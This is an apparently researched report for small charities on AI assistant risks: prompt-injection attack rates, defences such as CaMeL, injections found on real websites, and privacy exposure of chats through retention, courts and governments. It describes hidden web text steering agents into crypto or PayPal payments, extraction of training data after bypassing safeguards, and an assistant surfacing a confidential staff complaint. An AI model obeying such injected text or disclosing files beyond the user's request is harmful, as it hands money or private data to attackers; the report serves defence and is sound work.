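Anthropic's own figures for different models can't be meaningfully compared unless they use the same scenarios, attacker and unit. VentureBeat reported an attack success rate of about 31% for Opus 4.8 as a browser agent before safeguards, against 8.0% for the older Opus 4.5. This doesn't show that the newer model was about four times as easy to hijack, because the 8.0% is a share of all attacks. Counted by scenario, the older model's rate would probably have been much higher.

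AI companies don't all run the same kinds of test. VentureBeat compared four suppliers and found that Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in four settings, while OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks that arrived through connectors. Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since dropped the connector test because recent models score too well for it to be informative. Of these tests, it was probably the closest to how an office assistant is used, but a model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

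Rates from one test with fixed conditions are more useful. On LivePI, for instance, rates in the May 2026 results ranged from 10.7% for Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Gray Swan's test, Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8. A charity choosing between two assistants can reasonably give some weight to such a gap if it knows which models they run.

### What persistence does to a small rate

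An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the result of one doesn't affect the next, the chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 87%.

At Astra's average rate of 0.21%, the same calculation gives about a 34% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. If the attempts are independent, even a very low rate doesn't protect much against someone who can keep trying.

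If every attack attempt had the same, independent 1% chance of success, 200 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. That assumption doesn't hold, so the calculation can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Some situations are much easier to attack than others. An average of 1% could mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of a hundred and never succeed in the other 99. Two hundred attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would then have a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, not 87%. Variation of this kind makes the calculation overestimate the risk.

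In published results, repeated attacks succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent. In a Gray Swan test described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6 operating a screen without safeguards, the same calculation makes success almost certain by the 200th attempt, but the measured rate was 78.6%.

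However, an attacker who sees why one attempt failed can write a better one, so the chance of success rises with further attempts. In these tests, differences between scenarios seem to have mattered more than this learning, but a patient human attacker might learn faster than a test program.

If an attacker can subscribe to the same assistant that a charity uses, he can test his attack on his own account first. He can send himself 200 emails, see which of them works, and send the charity only that one. That message would have a much better chance of success than the single-attempt rate suggests. If he sent it to a thousand organisations with the same product, it might succeed at many of them on the same day, until the supplier found out and blocked it.

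### Filters, training and labels

Suppliers usually combine several defences. One is a detection filter, a separate program that examines incoming text or the model's planned actions and blocks whatever looks like an attack. The typical weakness of these filters is that they miss politely worded attacks, such as the email in EchoLeak. A stricter filter also blocks more genuine messages, including the many urgent requests that a legal-aid charity receives.

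Filters can still help a lot. Anthropic's first safeguards for its browser agent lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, but the improved version brought it down to 1.4%. The rates for three other Claude models fell from between 12% and 14% to about 2%. A supplier's statement that it "has safeguards" therefore means little without measured success rates.

Suppliers also train models on many examples to rank the system prompt above the user's request and to give no authority to text in an email or web page. OpenAI produces such examples with GPT-Red, which attacks the model during training. OpenAI reports that Astra now resists 99.99% of attacks in which a user tries to override the system prompt. But the ranking is a learned tendency, and nothing in the software enforces it.

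Labels are meant to help the model tell outside text, such as an email, from the user's request. The software may put markers around the text or alter it in a regular way. There is some evidence that this kind of information matters. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models summarise web pages that contained injected instructions, in 5,200 trials. When their software stripped the pages down to plain text, some smaller models obeyed in up to 8% of trials. When it kept the structure of the page, which shows what is a heading, a comment or hidden material, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The researchers had collected the instructions from real websites, and most were crude, so a skilled attacker would presumably do better.

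The reported success of all three methods depends heavily on the attacker. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers who adapted to each defence could defeat most of the twelve published defences tested.

### Designs that limit what outside text can trigger

Developers can also follow David C's advice to assume that some injections will succeed, and build the system so that they do little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six ways to build an agent, all meant to ensure that untrusted text cannot trigger any action with serious consequences once the agent has read it. Each gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

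In the most restrictive of these designs, the model only picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. A charity's chatbot that chose among twenty prepared answers could work like this. In another design, the agent writes down all its steps before it reads anything from outside. A malicious email can still distort the content of a step, but it can't add one. A third design gives each document to a separate model that returns only a simple answer, such as yes or no, so that a poisoned letter can't affect how the system reads the next one. The tool that labels incoming messages one at a time works much like this.

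*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) develops the idea furthest, with a system called CaMeL. Suppose a caseworker at the invented charity tells her assistant to send a client's appointment letter to the address in the client's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows.

1. A first model sees only the caseworker's request. It writes a short program: find the client's latest email, take the address from it, send the letter there. This model never reads the email.
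2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. It follows fixed rules and cannot be talked into anything.
3. When the program needs the address, a second model reads the email and returns it. This model has no access to the mailbox, the files or the internet, so an instruction hidden in the email has nothing to act on.
4. The software records where each piece of information came from and who may see it. The address carries a note that it came from an email.
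5. Before the letter goes out, the software checks the recipient and the contents against rules that people have set in advance. It then sends the letter, refuses, or asks the caseworker to approve.

The separation means text in an email can't change the plan. It can still supply a false address, which is why the last two steps matter. If someone has broken into the client's email account, the address will look legitimate, and only a suitable rule or an alert caseworker would stop the letter. Somebody also has to write the rules, and a caseworker who must approve thirty actions a day will soon approve them without looking.

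CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness less than one might expect. It completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel and banking jobs, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the protection. That is a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the ordinary agent could manage. The software enforces its rules on every task, whatever the model does, which is a much firmer assurance than a low attack success rate.

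The 7-point drop is an average over simulated jobs, however, and would probably be larger for open-ended work, such as "Go through this inbox and deal with whatever is urgent", where the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do next. CaMeL protects actions and the movement of data but not the accuracy of the text, so a landlord's hidden sentence could still keep a hearing date out of a summary.

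### Attempts on real websites

The open web is the easiest place to look for real attacks because anyone can scan it. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

The websites' own operators had placed 80.6% of the injections, and 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions. Most of the rest were in material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job advertisements. Many operators wanted AI tools to leave their content alone. Others wanted to expose bots by making them write something silly, or to get AI tools to recommend their business.

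Google scanned the same public archive and reached similar conclusions. It found pranks, attempts at self-promotion, and some instructions that website owners had added to improve AI summaries. A small number of instructions aimed to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were unsophisticated, and Google saw no significant use of the theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. Attacks in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the rise could have started from a very low base.

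The security company Forcepoint found more worrying examples in April. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), one page contained complete PayPal payment instructions for agents that can spend money, and another was written to steer them to a donation link. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint thought that similar wording on several sites pointed to shared tools.

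By July there was clearer evidence of criminal intent. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* covers an investigation by the security company Zscaler into a website that offered programmers fake software. Hidden text on the site told AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested the page on 26 models in a closed system, and four of them paid. The criminals' account had received some payments, but none for the amount the page demanded, so there is no sign that the attack caught a real victim.

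Criminals are also selling tools for prompt injection. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Proofpoint saw people develop and advertise these tools on closed forums. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work, and Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks. But if the tools do work, a price that low would let people who couldn't design a prompt injection attack themselves carry one out.

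These scans cover public web pages, not the emails and attachments that an office assistant reads. They also search for familiar phrases, so they would miss an attack that avoids those phrases, as the EchoLeak email did.

### First by vote, outside the top ten by incidents

Security specialists nevertheless regard prompt injection as the greatest risk. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. In the August 2026 edition, prompt injection came first for the third time in a row. According to SC Media, the leaking of sensitive information came second, and excessive agency, where a tool has more powers or freedom than it needs, came third.

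OWASP had previously relied on specialists' votes. This time it also collected records of 7,714 incidents from databases of software flaws and of harm caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs, a software-security company. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to sort by type of risk. Invicti, another security company, reports that the incidents counted for a quarter of the final ranking. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten if the ranking had been based on the incidents alone.

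OWASP attributes the gap to the effort spent on defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible for banks and software companies. But if it were the main reason, we would expect to see many serious attempts that failed, and the web scans found very few. The explanation would also be little comfort to a charity of twelve people, which has no team working on injection and depends on its supplier's built-in defences.

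Poor detection is a better explanation in some respects. The thefts described earlier left almost nothing for the user to see, and the Gray Swan competition tested whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user noticing. The rest of the OWASP data also fits, since Invicti notes that false information ranked far higher in the incident record than in the vote, and people can see a false answer and complain about it. The way incidents are classified could add to the effect. If an injected instruction made an agent delete files, the person reporting it might notice only the deleted files, and the case would count as excessive agency.

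Still, poor detection can't easily explain the whole gap. Criminals who steal money or demand a ransom have to reveal themselves at some point, and if this were happening on a large scale, some investigations would have traced it back to an AI assistant. The simplest explanation for most of the gap is that few criminals had bothered with prompt injection by early 2026. Ordinary phishing was cheap and worked well, and as Google points out, AI systems often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably even after an attacker took control of them. Agents are becoming more capable, which weakens that last reason and would fit with what Zscaler and Proofpoint found in July.

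Low use by criminals is reassuring for a charity whose main worry is fraud, but much less so for one worried about a government looking for a refugee's relatives or a violent ex-husband looking for an address. Such an attacker would need to send only a few emails to one inbox, which no scan of the web would detect, and would have no reason to let the charity know that the attack had worked.

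## What happens to information that staff type or upload?

Staff also send information to AI providers while doing their jobs, without any attacker being involved. Suppose a volunteer interpreter at the invented refugee legal-aid charity has written a two-page note of a meeting with a client. It includes the client's name, age, district and nationality, what happened to her husband, and which relatives are still in the country she fled. The caseworker needs the note in English by four o'clock for a housing application, so the volunteer pastes all of it into ChatGPT on her phone, using her personal account.

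### The path of one case note

The table follows the note through a personal ChatGPT account, under the terms that OpenAI published in 2026.

| Step | Who can read the note | What changes this |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | OpenAI, but not the networks in between | No setting |
| Account history | Anyone who can open the volunteer's account or unlocked phone | Deleting the chat, or starting in Temporary Chat |
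| Storage | OpenAI and some of its contractors | A zero-retention contract, which OpenAI offers for software built on its programming interface (API) |
| Safety review | Automated systems, then authorised staff and contractors | No setting |
| Training | People who work on improving the model; conceivably, users of a later model | An opt-out, or a business account |
| Deletion | Usually nobody after 30 days | A legal or security reason to keep the chat |

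Encryption protects the note on its way to OpenAI, but OpenAI has to decrypt it to produce an answer. Encryption also doesn't stop a browser extension from reading chats on the user's screen.

If a volunteer types a client's story into an AI tool using her own account, she may still have it in the account history on her phone months after she leaves the charity. The charity can't delete it and may not know it is there.

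OpenAI says a limited number of staff and contractors may read users' content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. The company asks people not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used", a description that fits a refugee's case note.

Staff at AI companies do read some users' conversations. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* reports that Anthropic's systems flagged a conversation in September 2026, a human team read it, and the company reported the user to the police. By the outlet's count, this was at least the third such conversation to reach police since August. A case note that describes torture or quotes a death threat may be more likely than most text to be flagged. A reviewer would probably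 see that the caseworker wasn't making the threat, but only after reading the note.

Reviewers may also read material just to check the quality of a tool's output. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* refers to reports that contractors checking the output of Microsoft Copilot's image editor could see users' prompts and uploaded photos. A volunteer who uses a consumer tool to brighten a photo of a client's passport could be showing the passport to a contractor.

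OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) explains that the company may train on conversations in personal accounts unless the user opts out, and that opting out covers only new conversations. Even after a user opts out, rating an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down may release the entire conversation for training, according to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*. By approving a good translation, the volunteer could unintentionally give OpenAI permission to use the case note.

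When a staff member deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from their account at once. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company then deletes its own copy within 30 days, unless it has legal, security or safety reasons to keep it, or has already removed identifying details and separated it from the account. Temporary Chat protects privacy better than an ordinary chat because it keeps the conversation out of the user's history and out of training, but OpenAI may still hold a copy for up to 30 days.

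### Paying for an account does not make it a business account

By default, OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT Plus and Pro, its paid plans for individuals, as it may with free accounts. Hive Mind, a learning site for civil society run by the nonprofit TechSoup, describes paid personal plans as "consumer plus", meaning that they offer more features but not the contract or controls that an organisation needs.

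The main providers all separate personal from business accounts, but their terms for personal accounts differ. The middle column gives OpenAI's terms as of 2026 and the other three companies' terms as of 2025. The last column is based on OpenAI's own pages and, for the other companies, Hive Mind's July 2026 summary.

| Provider | Personal account | Business account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on chats unless the user opts out; keeps them until the user deletes them | No training by default |
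| Anthropic | Trains on chats if a setting is on, and may then keep them for up to five years | No training by default |
| Google | May train on chats and have people review them; keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them | No training outside the customer's organisation without permission |
| Microsoft | May train on Copilot chats in some countries unless the user opts out | No training of the underlying models on Microsoft 365 Copilot prompts, answers or files |

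These terms change often. For example, a newer Anthropic privacy policy took effect on 10 September 2026. An organisation should therefore read the current terms for its exact plan before relying on any row.

In July 2026 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Business to nonprofits for $8 per user per month, paid annually. For the invented charity's twelve staff, this comes to $1,152 a year, not counting any accounts for volunteers. The offer doesn't include a Business Associate Agreement, the contract that US health privacy law requires when a supplier handles patients' records, so an American clinic would have to ask about the Enterprise plan instead.

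A business account gives the organisation control instead of the individual. An administrator can close a volunteer's account when she leaves. The administrator may also be able to read her chats, and the charity should tell her this in advance. But Hive Mind points out that staff can still paste sensitive notes into a private chat in an enterprise workspace, where the notes may remain for months and end up in the wrong document.

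A provider may store what people type even if it doesn't use it for training. If the charity's website chatbot runs on OpenAI's API, OpenAI doesn't train on visitors' questions unless the charity opts in. However, OpenAI's *Your data* explains that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and answers, and OpenAI normally keeps them for 30 days. Someone who types their asylum history into the chatbot has probably not considered this, so the charity should put a warning next to the text box.

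### Shared links that search engines found

If a volunteer sends a caseworker a link to a chat containing a translation, anyone who has the link can usually open the chat. In 2025, some shared chat links appeared in search results.

Fast Company reported in July 2025 that Google had indexed nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, some of them about health and family problems. Users had created a link and ticked a box that made the chat discoverable, with smaller text explaining that it could appear in web searches. OpenAI removed the option soon after the report and worked with search engines to take the pages down, but it could not remove copies that other people had already made.

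In August 2025 Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's assistant. When users pressed Grok's share button, it published the chat on a web page without warning them that search engines could find it.

This did not affect ChatGPT conversations that nobody had shared, so a simple precaution is to copy the translation into the case file instead of creating a link. Anyone who has already created links should delete them in the tool's settings, because deleting the message that contained a link leaves the page online.

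### Courts can override the delete button

In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because publishers suing it over copyright, including the New York Times, hoped to find evidence in them. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) states that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It didn't cover the Enterprise or Edu plans.

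OpenAI has since renamed the Team plan Business and now sells it to small nonprofits at a discount. OpenAI would have had to keep a charity's sensitive chats even if the charity had a business contract, its data was not used for training and its staff had deleted the chats. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025. That October, OpenAI said it still held some data from April to September, stored securely and accessible only to a small legal and security team. It also said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland or the UK.

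Some news reports confuse orders to preserve chats with orders to hand them over. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* says OpenAI was ordered in May 2025 to hand over more than 20 million deleted logs, but that order only required OpenAI to preserve data. The order to produce 20 million conversations came in November 2025 and covered a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had to remove identifying details before handing them over. A district judge upheld the November order on 5 January 2026.

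Any one case note was very unlikely to be in that sample. The reasoning in the January order matters more to a charity than that small risk, because other courts can use it. Six weeks later, Rakoff (2026) quoted the order in *United States v. Heppner* to support the view that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they have voluntarily disclosed to a chatbot company.

Bradley Heppner, a finance executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work out his defence before his arrest. When the FBI searched his home, it found about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued that the documents were protected by attorney-client privilege, which lets clients keep confidential communications with their lawyers from the other side. Judge Jed Rakoff disagreed. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected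 their inputs and could disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner's lawyers also had not asked him to use Claude. For similar reasons, the judge refused to protect the documents as work product, meaning material that lawyers or their agents prepare for a case.

A footnote in the ruling may matter most to legal-aid organisations. Some of what Heppner typed came from his lawyers and might have been privileged, but Rakoff held that Heppner gave up any such privilege by sharing it with Claude. On that reasoning, a client who pastes her lawyer's letter into a free chatbot because she can't read the English could lose privilege over its contents. The invented charity should warn clients about this and offer to translate its letters for them.

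*Heppner* is a single trial judge's ruling and applies American law to a defendant who acted alone. Rakoff suggested that the result might have differed if a lawyer had directed the defendant to use Claude. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs it with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where another court did protect AI-assisted work product.

Sources disagree on whether a business account would have helped. According to AI Law Wiki, tools with confidentiality assurances may be treated differently, whereas Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning extends to some enterprise services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. They can both be right, because business terms weaken the argument that the chat was never confidential, but the chatbot still isn't a lawyer, and Rakoff considered that enough to defeat the claim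 of privilege. A caseworker who uses an approved tool on a supervising lawyer's instructions is in a much better position than a client working alone.

The agents took Heppner's documents from his home, not from Anthropic. This seems to be common. Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts* cites a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 court cases over two years. According to Eleftheria Online's *Οι «εξομολογήσεις» μας στα chatbots δεν είναι τόσο ιδιωτικές όσο νομίζουμε*, a Greek account of the same review, many of these came from searches of users' own devices. In one Missouri case, a man let a police officer look through his phone without a warrant.

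### When a government asks the provider

Governments are asking OpenAI for chats more often. The company received 13 requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025. In the later period, it disclosed data in 62 cases, covering 84 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 content requests for the first half of 2026, along with 620 requests for other data, such as account details. Anthropic reported two content requests in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and provided data in both cases.

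These numbers are tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but governments don't choose accounts at random. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for an organisation that a government already regards as an opponent.

How easily a government can get chats depends partly on which country it governs. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before giving US authorities the content of chats, except in emergencies involving a risk of death or serious injury. Foreign governments usually have to go through treaties or similar channels, although the company may answer some foreign orders directly if that is consistent with US law and international human rights norms. Users in the EEA and Switzerland come under its Irish company, which requires a judge-authorised order from Irish authorities.

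OpenAI says it notifies the user before disclosing anything to a government, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. If the volunteer used her own account, the notice would go to her, and the charity and the client might not hear of it. Anthropic encourages government agencies to request data directly from its business customers where possible, which gives an organisation the chance to call a lawyer. Deleting chats once a dispute has begun may be too late, because American authorities can ask a provider to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they obtain a warrant. Deleting them may also be unlawful if a court could treat them as evidence.

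A government may be able to use the text of a prompt to find out who wrote it. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an American child safety case in which investigators asked OpenAI to identify a user from specific prompts, which the suspect had shared with an undercover officer in an anonymous chat. Abdalla considers the request appropriately narrow, but warns that governments could misuse the technique. For example, they could take a sentence from a leaflet they disliked and ask an AI company which user had drafted it.

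OpenAI asks agencies for enough information to identify an account unambiguously. This should rule out demands for a list of everyone who asked about a protest, but it isn't clear how well it would hold up against a court order for one.

The provider's records are a real risk for a group in conflict with the American government or a government that cooperates closely with it. For most other groups, their own phones and laptops are probably a greater risk. The government that the invented charity's client fled would have trouble getting a warrant in California, but its border police could make one of her relatives unlock a phone. If the relative has been using a chatbot to translate family messages, the chat history will show who the relative's contacts are and what they fear. Keeping short histories, using separate work accounts and leaving the chatbot app off any phone that crosses the border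 all help reduce this risk.

Private opponents can also seek a group's chats through the courts. OpenAI accepts civil subpoenas that come through a California court or, for users in the EEA and Switzerland, through the Irish system (OpenAI, 2026). It may object if the requester hasn't first tried to get the material from the other side in the lawsuit. A company suing a campaign group would therefore normally demand the chats from the group itself, and the group might have to hand them over.

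### Could a later model repeat the note?

Many people worry most that what they type into a chatbot will appear in an answer to someone else. Models can reproduce passages from their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without bypassing its safeguards, and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

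A famous novel is close to the easiest text to extract from a model, because the web contains many copies of it and quotations from it. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (2022) that models produced a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that occurred once. The researchers who extracted Harry Potter also had its opening words to start from, whereas a stranger looking for the client's note wouldn't know how it began.

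A secret that someone types once is therefore very unlikely to reappear, even if the provider trains on it. OpenAI also says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data. Still, the chance isn't zero. In 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr showed that about $200 worth of queries could make ChatGPT produce more than 10,000 passages from its training data, some containing real people's contact details. OpenAI blocked that method. Nobody outside the company can measure the risk for private chats, because only OpenAI knows which ones went into training.

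Text that staff paste repeatedly, such as a standard letter containing a shelter's confidential address, would be the most exposed. For the volunteer's note, turning off training is worth the minute it takes, but the copy in her account history is much more likely to cause harm than training is.

### What an eavesdropper can learn from encrypted traffic

Most chatbots send their answers a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words, but someone watching the connection can still see the size and timing of each packet of data. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether these patterns reveal what a conversation is about.

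Researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and mixed them with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They sent all of these to 28 commercial models, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained a program to pick out the money-laundering conversations from it. For many models, the program scored above 98% on a standard measure, where 100% means finding every target with no false alarms.

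An eavesdropper on a real network would face far more irrelevant traffic, so the researchers also estimated the results with 10,000 other conversations for every target. For many models, the program could still find between 5% and 20% of the target conversations without flagging any wrong ones. This is useful to a government that controls an internet provider and wants a few names to investigate. Such a government could train its own program to detect conversations about a chosen topic, such as asylum claims or a banned party.

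The method reveals only the topic, not the client's name or the words of the note, and the eavesdropper has to pick the topic in advance. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI responded by disguising packet sizes, for instance by adding random text of varying length to each answer. Microsoft said its change made the attack impractical. The study found that every defence it tested reduced the leak without removing it, and some providers had not acted by the time the study was published. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the traffic from the local network and internet provider, but the VPN company can then watch the patterns.

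This is a minor risk for most organisations. It matters where just asking about a subject is dangerous, and people there may prefer not to ask a chatbot about it on a local connection.

### Why removing the name is not enough

The obvious precaution is for the volunteer to delete the client's name before she pastes the note. The remaining details may still identify her. With invented numbers:

- 80,000 people live in the client's district.
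- 400 of them share her nationality.
- Nine of those are 34 years old.
- One of the nine is raising three children alone.

No single fact here would identify her on its own, but together they fit only one person. Carlés, in *Secure prompting for the use of artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, compares such combinations to a fingerprint and warns that they are especially revealing in small communities. A neighbour could recognise this family from these details alone. People outside minority groups can also be identified this way. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye estimated in 2019 that 15 demographic details would be enough to correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

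Vaguer details make the woman harder to identify. If the note gives the city instead of the district, "in her thirties" instead of 34, and "has children" instead of the exact family situation, it might fit 220 people. But someone who can tell from the account that the note came from a volunteer at the charity can ignore everyone who isn't a client. If the charity has 300 clients, twelve of them share her nationality, and three of those are parents in their thirties, the vague description still narrows the search to three people.

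Carlés therefore advises staff to change what they ask for as well as the text they enter. They can ask for a template, describe a general type of case, or invent an example based on several real ones. This suits much of a charity's writing. For example, a caseworker can ask how to structure a housing application for a single parent, then fill in the facts herself. The chatbot will be about as helpful as if she had uploaded the file.

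Translation is harder, because the caseworker needs the details. Replacing the client's name with a code offers some protection, but changing the date of an arrest or the name of a village could damage the client's case if somebody forgot to change it back. A note like this needs a human translator, an account that the charity has approved for personal data, or a model running on the charity's own computer.

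Carlés also says that some material, including lists of people at risk, may not belong in any AI system. The names of the client's relatives form such a list. A housing application doesn't need them, so the volunteer could have cut that paragraph before translating anything.

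## Can an AI assistant show internal documents to the wrong people?

An AI assistant that searches an organisation's own files can show them to the wrong colleague even without an attacker. This usually happens when the software is working as designed, because it searches everything the user has permission to open, and many people can open far more than anyone intended.

Suppose a volunteer interpreter at a refugee legal-aid charity asks the office assistant what is changing on the rota in March. The assistant correctly answers that the Tuesday session is moving to Wednesday. It adds, though she didn't ask, that another interpreter will no longer work with a certain caseworker because she has complained about his remarks to her. This information comes from a staff complaint in a folder called "Office 2021". A manager once shared the folder with everyone so that people could find the holiday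 forms, and somebody later saved the complaint there.

### From the question to the answer

The rota question goes through several stages, and each can fail separately.

1. The software identifies the user from the account she signed in with. If five volunteers share a login, the software can't tell them apart. If an account stays open after a volunteer leaves, she can still use it.
2. The software checks which files that account may open. The complaint passed this check because the folder's permissions were wrong. Some tools have no such check. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI in companies, notes that many retrieval systems start out by selecting whatever is closest in meaning to the question.
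3. Retrieval ranks the permitted passages by how well they match. The complaint mentions the rota, Tuesdays and a change of shift, so it ranks high. The ranking takes no account of how private a passage is.
4. In some products, a rule then removes files with a label such as "Confidential". Nobody had labelled the complaint.
5. The model writes an answer from the remaining passages. It may merge the complaint into a sentence about the rota, so that the volunteer doesn't notice the change of source. If she pastes the answer into a group chat, people with no access to the files will read it too.

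*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft employees, addresses that last problem. It argues that software should check the permissions of everyone who will receive the output, as well as those of the person asking. This would stop an assistant from putting a client's medical history into a letter to her landlord. Applied strictly, it would also stop the assistant from using any of the client's file for the letter, because the landlord can't open it, so the caseworker would have to add the necessary facts herself.

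Telling a model in its system prompt not to discuss personnel matters with volunteers is not a reliable permission check. A model has no built-in means of identifying who is asking, as *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) points out, and it may answer the same question differently when the wording changes. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a system that uses a language model to filter questions and answers according to the user's role. In tests with invented roles, the system made the right decision 85% of the time. An error rate of about one in seven is acceptable for a backup to an ordinary permission check, but far too high for the only safeguard.

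### Why old permissions matter more now

Nobody had found the complaint, although everyone had had access to it for years, because finding it would have meant opening a dull-looking folder and reading through holiday forms. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, says in the article that permission systems relied on friction to deter curious people, whereas AI agents "don't get frustrated or tired".

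Bargury also says that Zenity has seen "many cases" of agents revealing material to employees who shouldn't have had access. He gives no numbers, and his company sells monitoring for AI agents. But Microsoft, which has less reason to exaggerate a problem with its own product, calls oversharing one of the most common risks when organisations introduce Copilot. One cause is sharing links that work for the whole organisation. Staff create them to save time, but the links automatically make the information available to Copilot, according to *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (2026), a post on the administrators' blog Office 365 for IT Pros.

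The most detailed measurements come from Concentric AI, which sells software for finding overshared files. Its *Data Risk Report 2H 2025* covers a selection of its customers in the first half of 2025. On average, 57% of the records these customers had shared with their whole organisation contained sensitive information, rising to about 70% in healthcare. The report excludes values below 1,000 on the assumption that those customers had already fixed the problem, which probably raises the averages.

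Concentric AI also says that Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per customer. Customers averaged a little over 3,000 interactions with Copilot in the same period, which is nearly a thousand records per interaction. That is too many for a person to read, so most presumably never appeared in an answer. The report doesn't show how often somebody saw a document they shouldn't have.

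*Proactive Steps Needed to Mitigate AI's Impact on Data Security*, from British Columbia's professional body for accountants (CPABC), cites an average of more than 25,000 sensitive folders per organisation open to all employees. It adds that 88% of organisations still had working accounts for former staff or contractors, with an average of 15,000 such accounts each. These are clearly very large organisations. A charity with twelve staff has far fewer files but may well have shared a larger proportion of them with everyone, because that is the easiest way to run a small office.

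### The Copilot fault of early 2026

Labels are meant to protect material that access permissions don't restrict. In Microsoft 365, an organisation can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule to stop Copilot from processing anything with that label. For several weeks in early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some of these emails anyway.

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In an advisory issued on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault. But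 on 19 February Microsoft was still monitoring the rollout, which it expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February.

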